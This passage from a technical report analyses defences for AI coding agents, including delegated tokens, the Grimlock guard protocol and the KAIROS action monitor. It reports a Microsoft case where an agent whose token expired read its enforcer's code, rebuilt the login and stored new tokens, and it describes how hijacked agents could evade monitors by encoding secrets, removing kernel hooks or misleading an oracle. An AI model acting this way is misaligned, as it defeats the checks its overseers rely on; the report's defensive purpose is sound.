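4. Envoy's extension sends Alice's token to Keycloak, which returns a new one that names both Alice and summarizer-tech.
5. The agent service forwards the new token to the document service over mutual TLS.
6. The document service checks Keycloak's signature and asks a policy engine whether this user and this agent may read the document.

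The agents' programmers write no code for any of this. Other projects also exchange tokens outside the agent. agentgateway (2026), an open-source gateway, has added support for RFC 8693 and Microsoft's equivalent. Ping Identity describes a design in which a new token is requested at each service boundary, with the workload's SPIFFE token as the actor token. Red Hat's version demonstrates software still in development, and Red Hat reports no attack tests.

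A compromised service inside the cluster could present a stolen token over its own mutual TLS connection, because it has a valid certificate of its own. Red Hat's argument that mutual TLS stops a token thief therefore holds only for thieves outside the cluster. Binding the token to the original service's certificate would stop the compromised service too. RFC 8705 defines such a binding, but Red Hat's sample tokens don't contain one, and Red Hat cites the RFC only for its other function, which lets a client log in to the token issuer with a certificate.

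The order of the names is also unusual. RFC 8693 puts the user in the `sub` claim and the agent in `act`, but Red Hat puts the agent in `sub` and the user, Alice, in `act`. With one agent, this does little harm if the recipient checks the permissions of both. If summarizer-tech passes the work to a second agent, Red Hat's format moves Alice one level deeper, inside the first agent's entry. RFC 8693 requires recipients to base access decisions on the top-level claims and the current actor, and to treat deeper entries as information only, so a recipient that followed this rule would ignore Alice's limits. Red Hat's policy engine avoids the problem by checking everyone in the chain.

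### Permissions that the user and the agent share

Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) gives the rule for combining the two names:

effective permissions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions

The symbol ∩ means what the two sets have in common. In the demonstration, Bob belongs to the finance and administration departments and can read three of five documents, one for each of his departments and one public. The agent summarizer-tech may read finance and engineering documents. When Bob works through it, he can read only the finance document and the public one.

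Each half of the rule prevents a different abuse. If the recipient checked only the agent's permissions, Bob could use the agent to read engineering documents, making it a confused deputy. If the recipient checked only Bob's permissions, a hijacked agent could read the administration document, which the agent never needs. The rule does not prevent misuse of permissions that the user and the agent share. If Dana and the repair agent may both change the payment code, an attacker who hijacks the agent while it works for her can change it too.

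Red Hat's policy engine also refuses any agent request without a user. Many agents start from an event rather than a person's request, as the repair agent does when somebody files a ticket. The company could require an engineer to assign each ticket and put that engineer's name in the token. This would record who approved the work, but it wouldn't make the ticket's text any safer.

### A token for one test run

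Suppose Dana assigns a ticket about the search page, and the repair agent asks the test agent to test its fix. The issuer could create this token for the repair guard:

```
{
  "iss": "https://issuer.company.example",
  "sub": "dana@company.example",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://company.example/agent/repair" },
  "aud": "spiffe://company.example/guard/test",
  "scope": "run-tests:search-page:commit-4f2c91",
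  "iat": 1791367200,
  "exp": 1791367500,
  "jti": "token-5521",
  "cnf": { "x5t#S256": "hash of the repair guard's certificate" },
  "channel": "hash of this connection's exported value"
}
```

The first claim identifies the issuer. The next four allow the repair agent, acting for Dana, to ask the test guard to run the tests on one version of the search page. The token is valid from 10:00 to 10:05 UTC on 7 October 2026, and `iat` and `exp` give these times in seconds since 1970. `jti` is a serial number. `cnf` holds the certificate's hash, as specified in RFC 8705, but the company would have to define `channel` itself.

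| Attempted misuse | Check that fails |
|---|---|
| A thief copies the token and presents it from another machine | The certificate does not match `cnf` |
| The thief has the repair guard's private key as well | The new connection's exported value does not match `channel` |
| Someone sends the token to the guard of a different agent | That guard's name does not match `aud` |
| Someone changes the scope to cover the payment code | The issuer's signature does not match the altered text |
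| Someone presents the token at 10:06 | The time is later than `exp` |
| The repair guard sends it twice before 10:05 on the same connection | None, unless the test guard records `jti` and refuses repeats |

The test guard has to make all of these checks, since an issuer cannot force a recipient to read a claim. The expiry check also needs a trustworthy clock, which a confidential VM lacks. An administrator who set the host's time back might therefore keep an old token valid. Binding the token to the connection limits this risk, because the token becomes useless when the connection closes.

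Even a narrowly scoped token can permit a lot. A token to test this commit also lets the repair agent's code run on the test machine, and only the test agent's own sandbox and guard can limit what that code does.

### Five minutes or ninety days

A 90-day key is valid for 25,920 times as long as a five-minute token. If both are bearer credentials and a thief copies each at a random moment while it is valid, the thief has an average of 45 days to use the key and two and a half minutes to use the token.

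Short-lived tokens have the greatest advantage over long-lived keys when nobody exploits a leak immediately. An attacker who finds a day-old token in a log file can't use it because it has expired, whereas a 90-day key that leaked at a random moment in its lifetime has an 89 in 90 chance of still working a day later.

Shortening a token's lifetime does not make it proportionally safer. A script needs only a few seconds to push a commit, and at ten a second it could send 3,000 requests in five minutes. Binding and narrow scope matter more than a short lifetime against an attacker who uses a stolen token immediately, because expiry gives little protection in that case.

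An agent that runs continuously needs 288 five-minute tokens a day, so a thousand agents would send the issuer about 3.3 requests a second. That is a modest load for most servers, though issuing a separate token for every action would increase it.

### A hijacked agent that can still ask for tokens

The arithmetic applies only to a thief who can't get another token. A hijacked agent can keep sending requests to its guard, which keeps getting tokens as long as the requests fit the policy. If *T* is the time until somebody stops the agent and *L* is a token's lifetime, the agent keeps its authority for up to *T* + *L*. Suppose an attacker hijacks the repair agent at 09:00 and the company stops it at noon. The guard may have obtained 36 five-minute tokens by then, and the last expires by 12:05. One-minute tokens would reduce the maximum from 185 minutes to 181.

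To shorten *T*, the company has to detect the problem sooner or set a deadline in advance. Teleport's *Secure Agent Environment* recommends limiting how long the virtual machine runs. If the repair agent's virtual machine stops after an hour, the agent's authority ends within about 65 minutes even if nobody has noticed the problem, provided the agent can't start a replacement machine or leave a program running elsewhere. The issuer can enforce a similar limit by refusing to issue tokens after the task's deadline. Cloudflare notes that an operator can invalidate an agent's identity token when the agent finishes its work, which also stops later exchanges.

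### Renewal and revocation

Each renewal lets the issuer check again that the ticket is still open, that Dana still has access and that the guard's measurement is still on the approved list, but an issuer that renews automatically skips these checks. OAuth also has refresh tokens, which are longer-lived credentials that a client uses to get new access tokens. Jones and colleagues expect that an issuer will typically not provide a refresh token when it exchanges one temporary credential for another, but they allow it for work that continues after the user has left. A thief who gets a usable refresh token can keep getting new access tokens after the first one expires.

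Certificate renewal can also interrupt work, because under Campbell and colleagues' rule a token stops working when the client changes its certificate. If the guard changes its certificate once an hour, a five-minute token issued at a random moment has a 1 in 12 chance of becoming unusable before it expires. If that happens, the guard can request a new token.

RFC 8693 treats a token exchange as a one-time event that does not closely link the new token to the old one. If the company revokes Dana's token, the one that the repair guard got in exchange can keep working until it expires. An attacker might also keep access indefinitely by exchanging each token, just before it expires, for one with a full new lifetime. The issuer can prevent this by never letting the new token outlast the old one. The issuer should also authenticate the client, since RFC 8693 warns that otherwise anyone with a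 stolen token could exchange it for others. A claim called `may_act` in Dana's token can name the agent that may act for her, so the issuer can refuse any other agent.

A recipient can instead check each token with the issuer when it arrives, a process called introspection in OAuth. Revocation then takes effect at the next request, but every request has to wait for the issuer's answer. If a token is bound to a connection, a guard can make it useless immediately by closing that connection.

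### The issuer as a point of failure

If the issuer fails, guards can't replace their five-minute tokens, and every agent that needs one stops within five minutes. One-hour tokens would let most agents keep working during a short failure, but would also give thieves more time to use a stolen token. Running several copies of the issuer keeps the service available but puts the means to create tokens in more places.

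A break-in at the issuer is worse, because someone who steals its signing key can create a token for any agent and any recipient. Short lifetimes are no defence, since the thief can create new tokens until the recipients stop accepting that key. An issuer can reduce the risk by running in a confidential VM and using separate keys for separate groups of recipients.

Some issuers also hold credentials for outside services. In Red Hat's *The last mile* (2026), a gateway is the only component with the master credentials for Amazon storage, GitHub and databases. For Amazon storage, the only service Red Hat has built this for, the gateway checks the agent's token and identifies the permissions that the agent and user share. It then asks Amazon for temporary credentials limited to the folders those permissions cover. If the agent and user share no permissions, the gateway refuses the request without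 contacting Amazon. The temporary credentials last 15 minutes in the demonstration and can last up to 12 hours.

Amazon grants only what both the gateway's role and the session policy allow. The session policy is a list that the gateway sends with each request. Red Hat calls this a backstop, because a bug in the gateway can't grant more than the session policy allows. But the gateway writes the session policy, so a bug could make it too broad, and then only the role's permissions limit the damage. The agent also receives the temporary credentials directly, so an attacker's script could copy them and use them elsewhere until they expire. A guard could hold the credentials instead of the agent.

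### Narrowing along a chain of agents

The test agent might ask a third agent to examine the results. Red Hat applies its rule to everyone in the chain, so that the permissions after *n* agents are

*P* = *U* ∩ *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ … ∩ *Aₙ*

where *U* is the user's permissions and *A*₁ to *Aₙ* are the agents'. Each step can remove permissions but never add any. In the demonstration, Alice has engineering and finance, the first agent has the same two, and a second agent, reviewer-ops, has engineering and administration. Only engineering remains.

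A recipient that follows RFC 8693 ignores the earlier agents, so it is safer for the issuer to calculate *P* at each exchange and write the result in the new token's scope. The recipient then enforces the narrower limit without interpreting the history.

Strict narrowing can cause problems when one agent provides a service to another. The test agent may need a test database that the repair agent has no reason to open. If every agent in the chain must have permission for the database, the company has to grant that permission to the repair agent too, which widens the authority of the agent that reads strangers' tickets. The test agent could instead use the database under its own authority and offer the repair agent only the fixed operation "run these tests". The company would then have to make sure this operation could not turn the test agent into a confused deputy.

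Okta's *Are you AI-ready?* argues that by the third step of a chain there is no cryptographic link to the original user. Nested claims provide some link because the issuer signs the whole list, but the recipient has only the issuer's record and no signatures from the individual participants. That may be enough inside one company, but it is weaker across several companies with different issuers.

Some newer token formats let a holder narrow a token without asking the issuer. A macaroon does this with a keyed hash, HMAC. The issuer has a secret *K* and computes *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier). Anyone who adds a restriction computes

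*sᵢ* = HMAC(*sᵢ*₋₁, restriction *i*)

and passes on the list of restrictions with only the latest value. The next holder can add a restriction but can't remove one, because nobody can feasibly work back from *sᵢ* to *sᵢ*₋₁. The recipient uses *K* to recompute the chain. Biscuit tokens, which Red Hat is considering, achieve the same effect with public-key signatures, so the recipient needs no secret. In both formats, a hostile agent that holds the wider token can simply leave the restriction out, so a guard should add it before the agent or the next recipient gets the token.

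### Standards for agent identity

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include staff of Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, applies existing workload-identity and OAuth standards to agents and does not define a new protocol. The IETF's workload identity group, WIMSE, has since adopted the draft under a new name, according to the draft's September 2026 page. The group has therefore agreed to develop the text, but it is not yet a standard. In *Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth (editor's copy)*, posted to the group's mailing list, Bu (2026) favours treating the component that uses credentials separately from the agent's planner, so that this component, which could be a guard, still enforces a narrower policy if a prompt injection misleads the planner.

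How to record delegation chains is less settled. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that RFC 8693 has no common rules for preserving and checking a chain across successive exchanges. They propose six alternative formats, which differ, among other things, in how much of the chain a recipient can read. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a consistent way to name the actor across several kinds of token, which would prevent differences like the one between Red Hat's format and the standard's. Both are individual drafts, so an operator who connects agents from different suppliers has to check how each supplier fills in `sub` and `act`.

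## What happens, step by step, when one guarded agent calls another?

Grimlock, the design from Roblox, combines interception, attestation and scope tokens in one protocol for calls between agents. Wu and colleagues presented it in March 2026 at AgenticOS, a workshop alongside the computer-systems conference ASPLOS. The workshop's web page, *Agentic OS* (2026), lists it as a vision paper, a category of one or two pages for early-stage ideas. Submissions received at least two reviews, and the workshop had no formal proceedings. The paper describes an architecture and a protocol but reports no measurements, attack tests or proof. The combination is untested, though its main parts exist elsewhere. Sardar, for example, lists Google and Microsoft among the users of post-handshake attestation.

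### Threat model and aims

Wu and colleagues assume two kinds of attacker. One controls the network and can read, replay or relay messages, or pose as either end. The other is a malicious or faulty agent, which may open its own sockets, use its own network code or try to widen its permissions. They also distrust the host's network and the surrounding infrastructure. The design has three aims:

- No-bypass: all of the sandbox's traffic crosses the guard.
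- Channel binding: an authorization works only on the connection it was made for.
- Least privilege: an agent that delegates work passes on limited permissions, and the system keeps a record that people can audit.

Each agent runs in its own confidential VM. The guard runs in a separate confidential VM and serves all the agents on its host. Other parties should trust these VMs only after attestation.

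### The twelve steps

Suppose the repair agent wants the test agent to run the tests on its fix. The slides by Wu and colleagues divide such a call into twelve steps, and most steps prevent a particular failure.

1. The repair agent's program calls `connect` with the test agent's address and port 8080, as it would without Grimlock. If the design required a special function instead, a script that didn't use it would either fail or escape the checks.
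2. An eBPF hook changes the destination to 127.0.0.1, port 15001, where the repair guard listens. Without the redirection, the agent would contact the other host directly and the repair guard could not limit the call.
3. The repair guard starts a TLS 1.3 handshake with the test guard by sending its key share. Without new key shares, the guards would have no fresh secret to encrypt the connection or to derive the binding value in step 8.
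4. The test guard returns its key share, certificate and Finished message. If it didn't authenticate itself, anyone on the network path could answer in its place.
5. The repair guard sends its own certificate and Finished message. Otherwise the test guard would have an encrypted connection to an unknown caller.
6. Both guards hand the encryption of the connection over to their kernels. Leaving this out would not weaken security, because the guards' TLS libraries could do the same work.
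7. One guard sends the other a challenge that contains a nonce, the requested scope and the audience (the intended recipient). Without the nonce, old evidence from the same connection could pass as new. Without the scope and audience, evidence for a small request could support a larger one.
8. The challenged guard returns hardware-signed evidence that includes H(cb), a hash of the binding value. Without evidence, a stolen certificate key would be enough to impersonate the guard. Without H(cb), an attacker could relay a real guard's evidence from another connection.
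9. A remote verifier checks the evidence against the operator's policy and issues a scope token containing the scope, audience, expiry time and H(cb). If it didn't check, an altered guard could get a token too. Without a token, the test guard would know who was calling but not what the caller was allowed to do.
10. The repair guard sends the token and the agent's data. If it sent the data earlier, the test guard would receive a request that nobody had authorized.
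11. The test guard checks the token's scope, audience and expiry time, and compares H(cb) with the value for its own connection. If it skipped this step, an expired token or one from another connection would work.
12. The test guard releases the decrypted data to the test agent's sandbox. If it did this before checking the token, the test agent could act on a request that the guard was about to refuse. If the encrypted connection ended inside the sandbox instead, the agent's own code could read the data without waiting for the guard.

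### The binding value

The guards compute the binding value as

cb = Exporter(TLS, label, ctx)

Exporter and the label work as they do in the post-handshake draft by Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, and ctx contains the nonce, the audience and the requested scope. For the repair agent's call, the audience is the test guard and the scope could be `run-tests:search-page:commit-4f2c91`. If any part of ctx changes, cb changes too.

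The scope belongs in ctx because the verifier doesn't have the connection's secret and so can't check which scope went into H(cb). A caller could name the search page in the challenge and then ask the verifier for a token that covers the payment code. The test guard has the secret, so it can recompute cb with the scope and audience in the token and refuse the token if the hash doesn't match.

Grimlock's cb is not the standard TLS 1.3 channel binding value, although Wu and colleagues say that they use standard bindings. It comes from the same function, but *Channel Bindings for TLS 1.3* (Whited, 2022) defines the standard value with a fixed label and an empty context. That value stays the same for the whole connection, so Whited forbids using it for more than one authentication exchange on a connection. A new nonce lets Grimlock's guards repeat the exchange.

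The paper gives neither the label nor the format of ctx. Two implementations that joined the fields differently would compute different values and reject each other's tokens. The format also has to produce different bytes for different combinations of audience and scope.

Putting the scope in cb means narrow tokens require more frequent attestation, because each new scope needs new evidence even on an open connection. If 50 agents shared a guard with TLSLatch's limit of about 270 requests a second, each could make only about five attested calls a second. The guards could instead attest a connection once and then obtain several tokens for it.

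Distance also adds delay. The challenge comes after the handshake, so the agent's data waits at least one more round trip, plus the time to produce and check the evidence. When Gu and colleagues simulated a 100-millisecond round trip, TLSLatch added only about 4 milliseconds because it produces evidence during the handshake. Grimlock's hosts keep a control channel open between them so some authorization can proceed while a connection opens, but the guards must still wait for evidence because they can't compute cb until they have the connection's secret.

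### Encryption in the kernel

Step 6 uses kTLS, a Linux facility that encrypts and decrypts TLS data inside the kernel. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel TLS*, a program's TLS library still performs the handshake. The program then switches the socket to TLS mode with the call shown in the Grimlock slides. This call encrypts nothing until further calls give the kernel the keys for sending and for receiving. The guard then writes unencrypted data to the socket, and the kernel encrypts it in records of up to 16,384 bytes.

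Wu and colleagues chose kTLS for efficiency. A guard spends much of its time copying data between connections, and with kTLS the kernel can encrypt data directly from the guard's memory or from a file. Some network cards can take over the encryption. This should help most with large transfers, because for a short request, producing the evidence probably takes far longer than encrypting the data. The benefit also shrinks if the guard has to read the data to apply a rule. They add that kTLS requires no changes to the agent's code, but the same is true of any TLS software in the guard, because the agent takes no part in that connection.

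kTLS also gives the guard's programmers more to get right. The Linux kernel documentation warns that the kernel does not check whether a program has reused a key and nonce, a mistake that can expose encrypted data. If the other end changes its key during a connection, the kernel stops decrypting until the guard supplies the new one. The guard must also compute cb through its TLS library, since the keys it gives the kernel are not enough.

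### Evidence from one guard or both

The paper says "the responder" supplies evidence, but it isn't clear which guard this is. The term usually means the side that accepted the connection, which here is the test guard. But the receiving guard also re-validates the attestation result, which makes more sense if the result describes the repair guard.

Under either reading, one guard provides no evidence for the live connection. If only the repair guard attests, an attacker who has stolen the test guard's certificate key can collect the company's unreleased source code. If only the test guard attests, an attacker with the repair guard's key can challenge the real test guard, send its evidence to the verifier and perhaps obtain a token for the attacker's own connection. The attacker could then send code to run on the test machine. Attesting both guards when they start would not prevent either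 attack, because the attacker uses the stolen key on a different machine.

Both guards should therefore attest, and the mutual version of TLSLatch is one way to do it. The client sends its evidence first. The server checks it and includes the result in its own evidence, which the client checks before releasing any data. Each side's evidence names its role, so evidence from a client can't pass as evidence from a server. For a 1-kilobyte exchange, Gu and colleagues found that mutual attestation took 2.78 milliseconds longer than attesting the server alone.

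### The kernel that runs the hooks

In the workshop version of the paper, a diagram by Wu and colleagues shows the no-bypass hooks in the Linux kernel of the agent's own virtual machine. This fits their distrust of the host, because a hostile host cannot simply switch the hooks off. But the agent's code also runs on that kernel. An agent that gained root there, or exploited a kernel flaw, could remove the hooks and send packets straight to the host's network. Evidence collected before the break-in would not reveal the change. The test guard would still refuse a call without a valid token, but the agent could send the company's source code to an attacker's web server, which would not require one.

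A firewall on the host would stop an agent that had compromised its own kernel, and the hooks would still work if someone turned the firewall off.

Step 2 uses the address 127.0.0.1, which always means the local machine, but the guard runs in a different virtual machine. The slides may simplify the route, or the agent's virtual machine may contain a small program that forwards connections to the guard. That program would run next to hostile code and need protection from it.

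### The link between sandbox and guard

Traffic between the agent's virtual machine (VM) and the guard's normally crosses the host's virtual network. Reshetova and Bilbao warn in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* that a misbehaving host has full control over data travelling between a confidential VM and the devices the host manages. Tsirkin and Hajnoczi (2023) explain in *The VIRTIO Lessons* that this is because the VM copies outgoing data to unencrypted memory, where the network device can reach it. They recommend encrypting network traffic with TLS.

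Grimlock's TLS connection runs only from guard to guard. The paper does not describe any protection for the link between each guard and its sandbox, and the release of plaintext in step 12 suggests that this link is unprotected unless the agents add their own encryption. If it is unprotected, either host could read the source code, and the test agent's host could change a failed test to a passed one. A host might also spoof the repair agent's address, and the repair guard could then obtain a genuine token for the host's request.

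*Arca* (2026), a design for confidential containers, encrypts the local channel between the host and the virtual machine and ties the messages to the machine's attested identity. Grimlock needs similar protection between the sandbox and the guard to meet its threat model.

### Scope, caller and expiry

The repair agent's `connect` call contains an address and a port, but nothing about search pages or commits. The guards need the requested scope to compute cb, but Wu and colleagues do not explain where it comes from. An operator could set one scope for all calls from the repair agent to the test agent, which would make every token equally broad. The company's ticket system could give the guard a narrower scope for each task, or the guard could hold the agent's first request and read the commit from it. If the agent supplies the scope, the issuer has to limit which scopes the agent can request.

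The token fields in the slides include neither the agent's name nor the user's. The certificate from step 5 doesn't identify the agent either if it names only the guard, which serves every agent on its host. The receiving guard is supposed to check identity, so a full token may contain more fields, or the control channel may carry the names. Without these names, the test guard could not combine the user's permissions with the agent's, and a record of the tokens would not show who had asked for what.

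The paper calls the tokens short-lived but gives no lifetime and no way to revoke them. It also doesn't say whether the test guard checks the expiry time again after the first data arrives. If it doesn't, a five-minute token could open a connection that lasts all day. The test guard should close the connection at expiry or require a new token. Guards may also cache a peer's authentication for later connections, and the paper sets no limit on how long, so other guards might keep accepting a guard for some time after the company revokes its certificate.

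### Services without a guard

The protocol needs a guard at each end. The code host and an outside company's language-model service have no guard, so they can't answer the challenge or check a scope token. Grimlock's hooks also send connections bound for these services to the local guard, but the paper doesn't specify whether the guard blocks or forwards them. The repair agent could not work if the guard blocked them all.

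To support calls to outside services, an operator would have to add a second mode in which the guard uses ordinary TLS, inserts the service's key and applies request rules. Grimlock's attestation and tokens would not protect those calls. For an agent that mostly uses outside services, the request rules would matter more than the twelve-step protocol.

### A harmful request with a valid token

Suppose a malicious ticket has led the repair agent to add a "test" that searches the test machine for passwords. The agent requests tests on the right commit, both guards run approved software, and the token is new, so all twelve steps succeed and the test guard passes the request on. Grimlock authorizes a connection and a scope but does not evaluate the content the agent sends. Wu and colleagues' threat model includes an agent that tries to widen its scope, but not one that does harm within it.

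Even enforcing the scope takes more than the paper describes. If the repair agent sent a request to delete the test database with a token for running tests, a component on the receiving side would have to interpret the request and check it against the token's scope. The reply can also cause harm, because the test output enters the repair agent's prompt and may contain instructions.

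## Which limits can be fixed in advance, and which depend on the task?

A scope token can limit the repair agent to testing one commit, but somebody has to decide which tokens the issuer may create and which rules the guard applies to everything else. Some of these rules are the same for every ticket. The repair agent never needs to read the code host's key, for instance. Other rules depend on the ticket, such as whether the agent may push to the search page's repository.

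### Three tests

A hard boundary is a limit that an operator can set without knowing the task and enforce where the agent cannot change it. A soft permission is one that should be granted or denied depending on the task, the source of a value or the recipient. Three questions help to tell them apart.

- Can someone state the limit without knowing the task? "No connections except to the guard" passes this test. "No changes to unrelated files" fails it, because the ticket determines which files are related.
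- Can a program decide each case from the event itself? A call to `connect` contains the destination. A command to install a package contains the package's name, but not what its install script will do.
- Can the limit hold without exceptions while the agent is working? If engineers have to lift it every few days to get work done, an attacker can try to obtain the same exception.

What a check can detect depends on where it is placed. UT Austin's lecture slides *Permissions and sandboxing* give examples from a coding agent's settings. A rule that denies commands beginning with `rm -rf` does not stop a script that deletes the same files. A rule that keeps the agent's file-reading tool away from SSH keys does not stop `cat` from printing them. There are endless ways to write a deletion, but they all reach the kernel as one of a few system calls. An operator should therefore define a hard boundary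 by the effect it is meant to prevent, and check it at a point that every route to that effect has to cross.

The repair agent's possible acts sort as follows.

| Act | Same limit for every task? | Decided from the event? | Free of exceptions? | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Become root on the kernel that runs the hooks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Always refuse |
| Connect to anything except the guard | Yes | Yes | Yes | Always refuse |
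| Read the code host's key | Yes | Yes | Yes | Keep the key outside the sandbox |
| Delete a repository | Yes | Yes | Yes | Always refuse |
| Push to a branch | No | Yes, once the guard knows the branch | Yes | Fix the branch when the task starts |
| Contact an outside host after reading customer data | Yes | Only with a record of earlier reads | Mostly | Close the route after the read |
| Install a new package | No | Only the name and version | No | Approved list, or hold for a decision |
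| Change the login code | No | No | No | A person reviews the branch |

The branch rule depends on the task, but not on anything that happens during it. When Dana assigns the ticket, the company's ticket system can give the guard the repository and branch before the agent reads anything a stranger wrote. From then on, the guard can enforce the rule as strictly as a hard boundary. Many limits that look soft can be made hard in this way for the length of one task.

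### No root

An agent with root can remove the eBPF programs from the connect hook, rewrite the firewall and read other processes' memory. It can also add a certificate authority to the machine's trusted list, copy private keys from disk, and edit the local logs to hide all this. Every other limit that the same kernel enforces, such as a rule against contacting an attacker's server, therefore depends on the agent not having root.

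The same reasoning applies to any right over the system that enforces the limits. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in cloud services. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), by Microsoft engineers Mehta and Agarwal, describes an early design in which the agent's code ran on the same machine as the program that enforced policy and fetched credentials. When the agent's GitHub token expired during a test, the agent read that program's source code, rebuilt the login procedure, asked a researcher to complete the login, and saved the new tokens for later use. Mehta and Agarwal add that an agent sharing a machine with the hook that checks its commands can modify or kill that hook.

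On the code host, a repository administrator is the equivalent of root, because an administrator can remove a branch's protection. In Kubernetes, Narasimha denies agents permission to read stored secrets, create account tokens, run commands in other pods and change access rules, because each can lead directly to greater privileges.

Narasimha's sample sandbox includes these settings:

```
securityContext:
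  runAsNonRoot: true
  allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
  capabilities:
    drop: ["ALL"]
```

With `runAsNonRoot`, Kubernetes refuses to start a container that would run as root. With `allowPrivilegeEscalation` set to false, a process cannot gain more privileges than its parent, so programs such as `sudo` stop working. The last setting removes every Linux capability, including those needed to load a network hook. Narasimha also makes the container's main file system read-only and filters system calls. Install scripts that expect root will fail under these settings, so the company would have to build system packages into the sandbox's image.

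The settings leave several dangers untouched:

- A flaw in a shared kernel can still give an attacker root on the host.
- A process without root can open ordinary network connections, so the sandbox still needs egress rules.
- The process can read any file that its own account may read, including a key somebody left there.
- The code host checks the API key and knows nothing about Linux accounts. With the company's original key, a script without root could overwrite every repository.

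The rule applies to root on the enforcing kernel. In Microsoft's later design, the agent has full control inside its own small virtual machine and can install anything, because the network rules and credentials are outside. Root inside the virtual machine gives an attacker more ways to attack the hypervisor, but no direct way to change the rules. Grimlock's hooks lack this protection because they share a kernel with the agent.

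### Confinement and authorization

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) separates confinement from authorization. Confinement is a mechanism that holds each of the agent's external actions until a monitor releases it. Authorization is the policy that determines what the monitor releases. Operating-system designers have long separated mechanism from policy, which is useful here because people can build and test one mechanism for all tasks while the policy varies by task.

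KAIROS runs the agent in a small virtual machine. Changes to the working directory go into a temporary layer above the real files, and web requests go through a proxy that decrypts them. Hempel and colleagues claim that this arrangement guarantees three things: every outside effect passes through the monitor, no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and nobody outside observes an effect that the monitor refuses. These guarantees hold even if the agent is fully hostile, provided that there is no other channel to the outside, the model's provider does not work with the attacker, and the host and monitor function correctly. Hempel and colleagues offer no such guarantee for authorization, whose quality they can only measure.

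### What a monitor can enforce

The simplest monitor can only allow an action or stop the program. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), characterized exactly which policies such a monitor can enforce. They have to be safety properties, which means that a violation is already visible, and beyond repair, at some point during the run. Write a run as a sequence of events σ and the policy as the set *P* of acceptable runs. *P* is a safety property if

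for every σ ∉ *P*, there is a finite beginning τ of σ such that τρ ∉ *P* for every continuation ρ.

"No connections except to the guard" qualifies, because the first connection to anything else breaks the rule, whatever happens next. Basin and colleagues (2012) note that access rules based on earlier events also qualify. "The agent eventually reports the test results" does not, because an agent that has not reported yet may still do so.

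Lecture slides from Aarhus University (2025) give "no public output after secret input" as an example of a safety property that a monitor can check on a single run. Their other example, "public output does not depend on secret input", is closer to what a company wants. One run isn't enough to check it, because the monitor would have to compare the agent's message with what the agent would have sent if the secret, such as a password, had been different. Monitors therefore often enforce a stricter rule than the one people care about, and also block harmless messages.

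*More Enforceable Security Policies* describes monitors that can stop a program, suppress an action while the program continues, and insert actions of their own. Suppose the company allows a fix to reach the code host only if its tests pass, and the agent pushes before testing. A monitor that can only allow or stop actions has to refuse the push, because the tests might fail. One that can also suppress and insert actions holds the push, lets the agent run the tests locally, and sends the push if they pass.

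Holding an action helps only if a later event makes it possible to tell whether the action was good or bad. If the repair agent's patch weakens the login check, its run might contain no event that reveals this.

### Release, refuse or defer

Hempel and colleagues illustrate the value of waiting with an attack on a coding agent. The agent follows a setup guide from the internet that includes installing a pre-commit hook, a script that Git runs before each commit. Many legitimate guides include this step, so refusing all such hooks would break normal work. KAIROS writes the hook to the temporary layer and lets the agent continue. When the agent commits, the hook runs and tries to send the user's private key to an outside server. The monitor refuses the request, and the component that decides deferred cases uses the attempt as evidence to discard the hook, which was never in the real working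 directory.

For each effect *eᵢ*, the monitor considers the whole record of earlier events, σᵢ₋₁, and applies this rule:

δ(σᵢ₋₁, *eᵢ*) = REFUSE, if an explicit rule forbids *eᵢ*

δ(σᵢ₋₁, *eᵢ*) = RELEASE, if *eᵢ* passes the checks on its values and its data

δ(σᵢ₋₁, *eᵢ*) = DEFER, otherwise

The check on values requires each value that controls the effect, such as its destination, its recipient or the command it runs, to match something the agent received from a trusted source. If the company declares its ticket system's assignment a trusted source but not the ticket's text, a push to the assigned branch passes this check. A request to a web address that appears only in the ticket's text fails, so the monitor defers it. The check on data compares the sensitivity of the data the effect carries with the recipient's clearance.

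How an effect is deferred depends on its type. File changes stay in the temporary layer. If a request changes something on another machine and the agent does not need the real reply, the proxy holds the request and gives the agent a stand-in reply. A request that fetches a page cannot be held because the agent needs the page, so it has to be approved or refused before the proxy sends it. If later effects depend on a held one, the monitor holds them too and resolves them all together. If it discards them, it has to tell the agent, because the agent's context still contains the stand-in reply.

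A decision oracle makes the final choice. This can be a person, another policy program or, as in the tests, a language model. It receives the task, the policy, the deferred effects with the origin of each value, and the events that led to them. Its power is limited. If *F*, *R* and *D* are the effects that the policy refuses, releases and defers, then the monitor lets out

*R* ∪ *D*′, where *D*′ ⊆ *D*

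The oracle chooses *D*′. It can release only what the policy deferred and cannot override a refusal, so even if an attacker completely deceives it, it cannot release anything in *F*. If the oracle fails or returns something unreadable, the monitor treats that as a refusal.

This bound depends on the operator's forbidding rules. Without any, *F* is empty and a deceived oracle can release everything the policy defers. Hempel and colleagues left *F* empty in their experiments so that their own foresight would not improve the results, and KAIROS still reduced the rate of successful attacks on one benchmark from 47.0 to 2.7 percent. They say a real deployment needs forbidding rules to bound the oracle. A rule such as "Never delete a repository" therefore remains useful even with a good judge.

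The checks on provenance are much weaker than the confinement. The monitor recognises a value by comparing text, ignoring spaces and capitalization. An agent can evade this check by encoding a secret before sending it, so Hempel and colleagues exclude deliberate disguise from their claims about authorization. Only the confinement and the explicit refusals hold against the hostile agent that earlier designs assume. The oracle also reads untrusted text and can be manipulated by it. This happens most easily when the user's task tells the agent to follow a document, which is close to what Dana does when asking the repair agent to deal with a ticket.

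An attacker can also use a hook that does nothing for a week. The oracle would then have no evidence by the time the task ends, when the monitor has to decide.

### Limits that tighten during a task

Outbound contact after a sensitive read calls for a limit that changes as the agent works. The ClawLess rule from Lu and colleagues, which forbids all outgoing writes once the agent has read a sensitive file, has this form. They arrive at it by considering what a policy without time would have to assume. If *C* is the agent's context, *f* a sensitive file and *s* a socket to the outside, then

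Read ∈ P(*f*, Agent) ⇒ *f* ∈ *C*

Write ∈ P(*s*, Agent) ∧ *f* ∈ *C* ⇒ Leaked(*f*)

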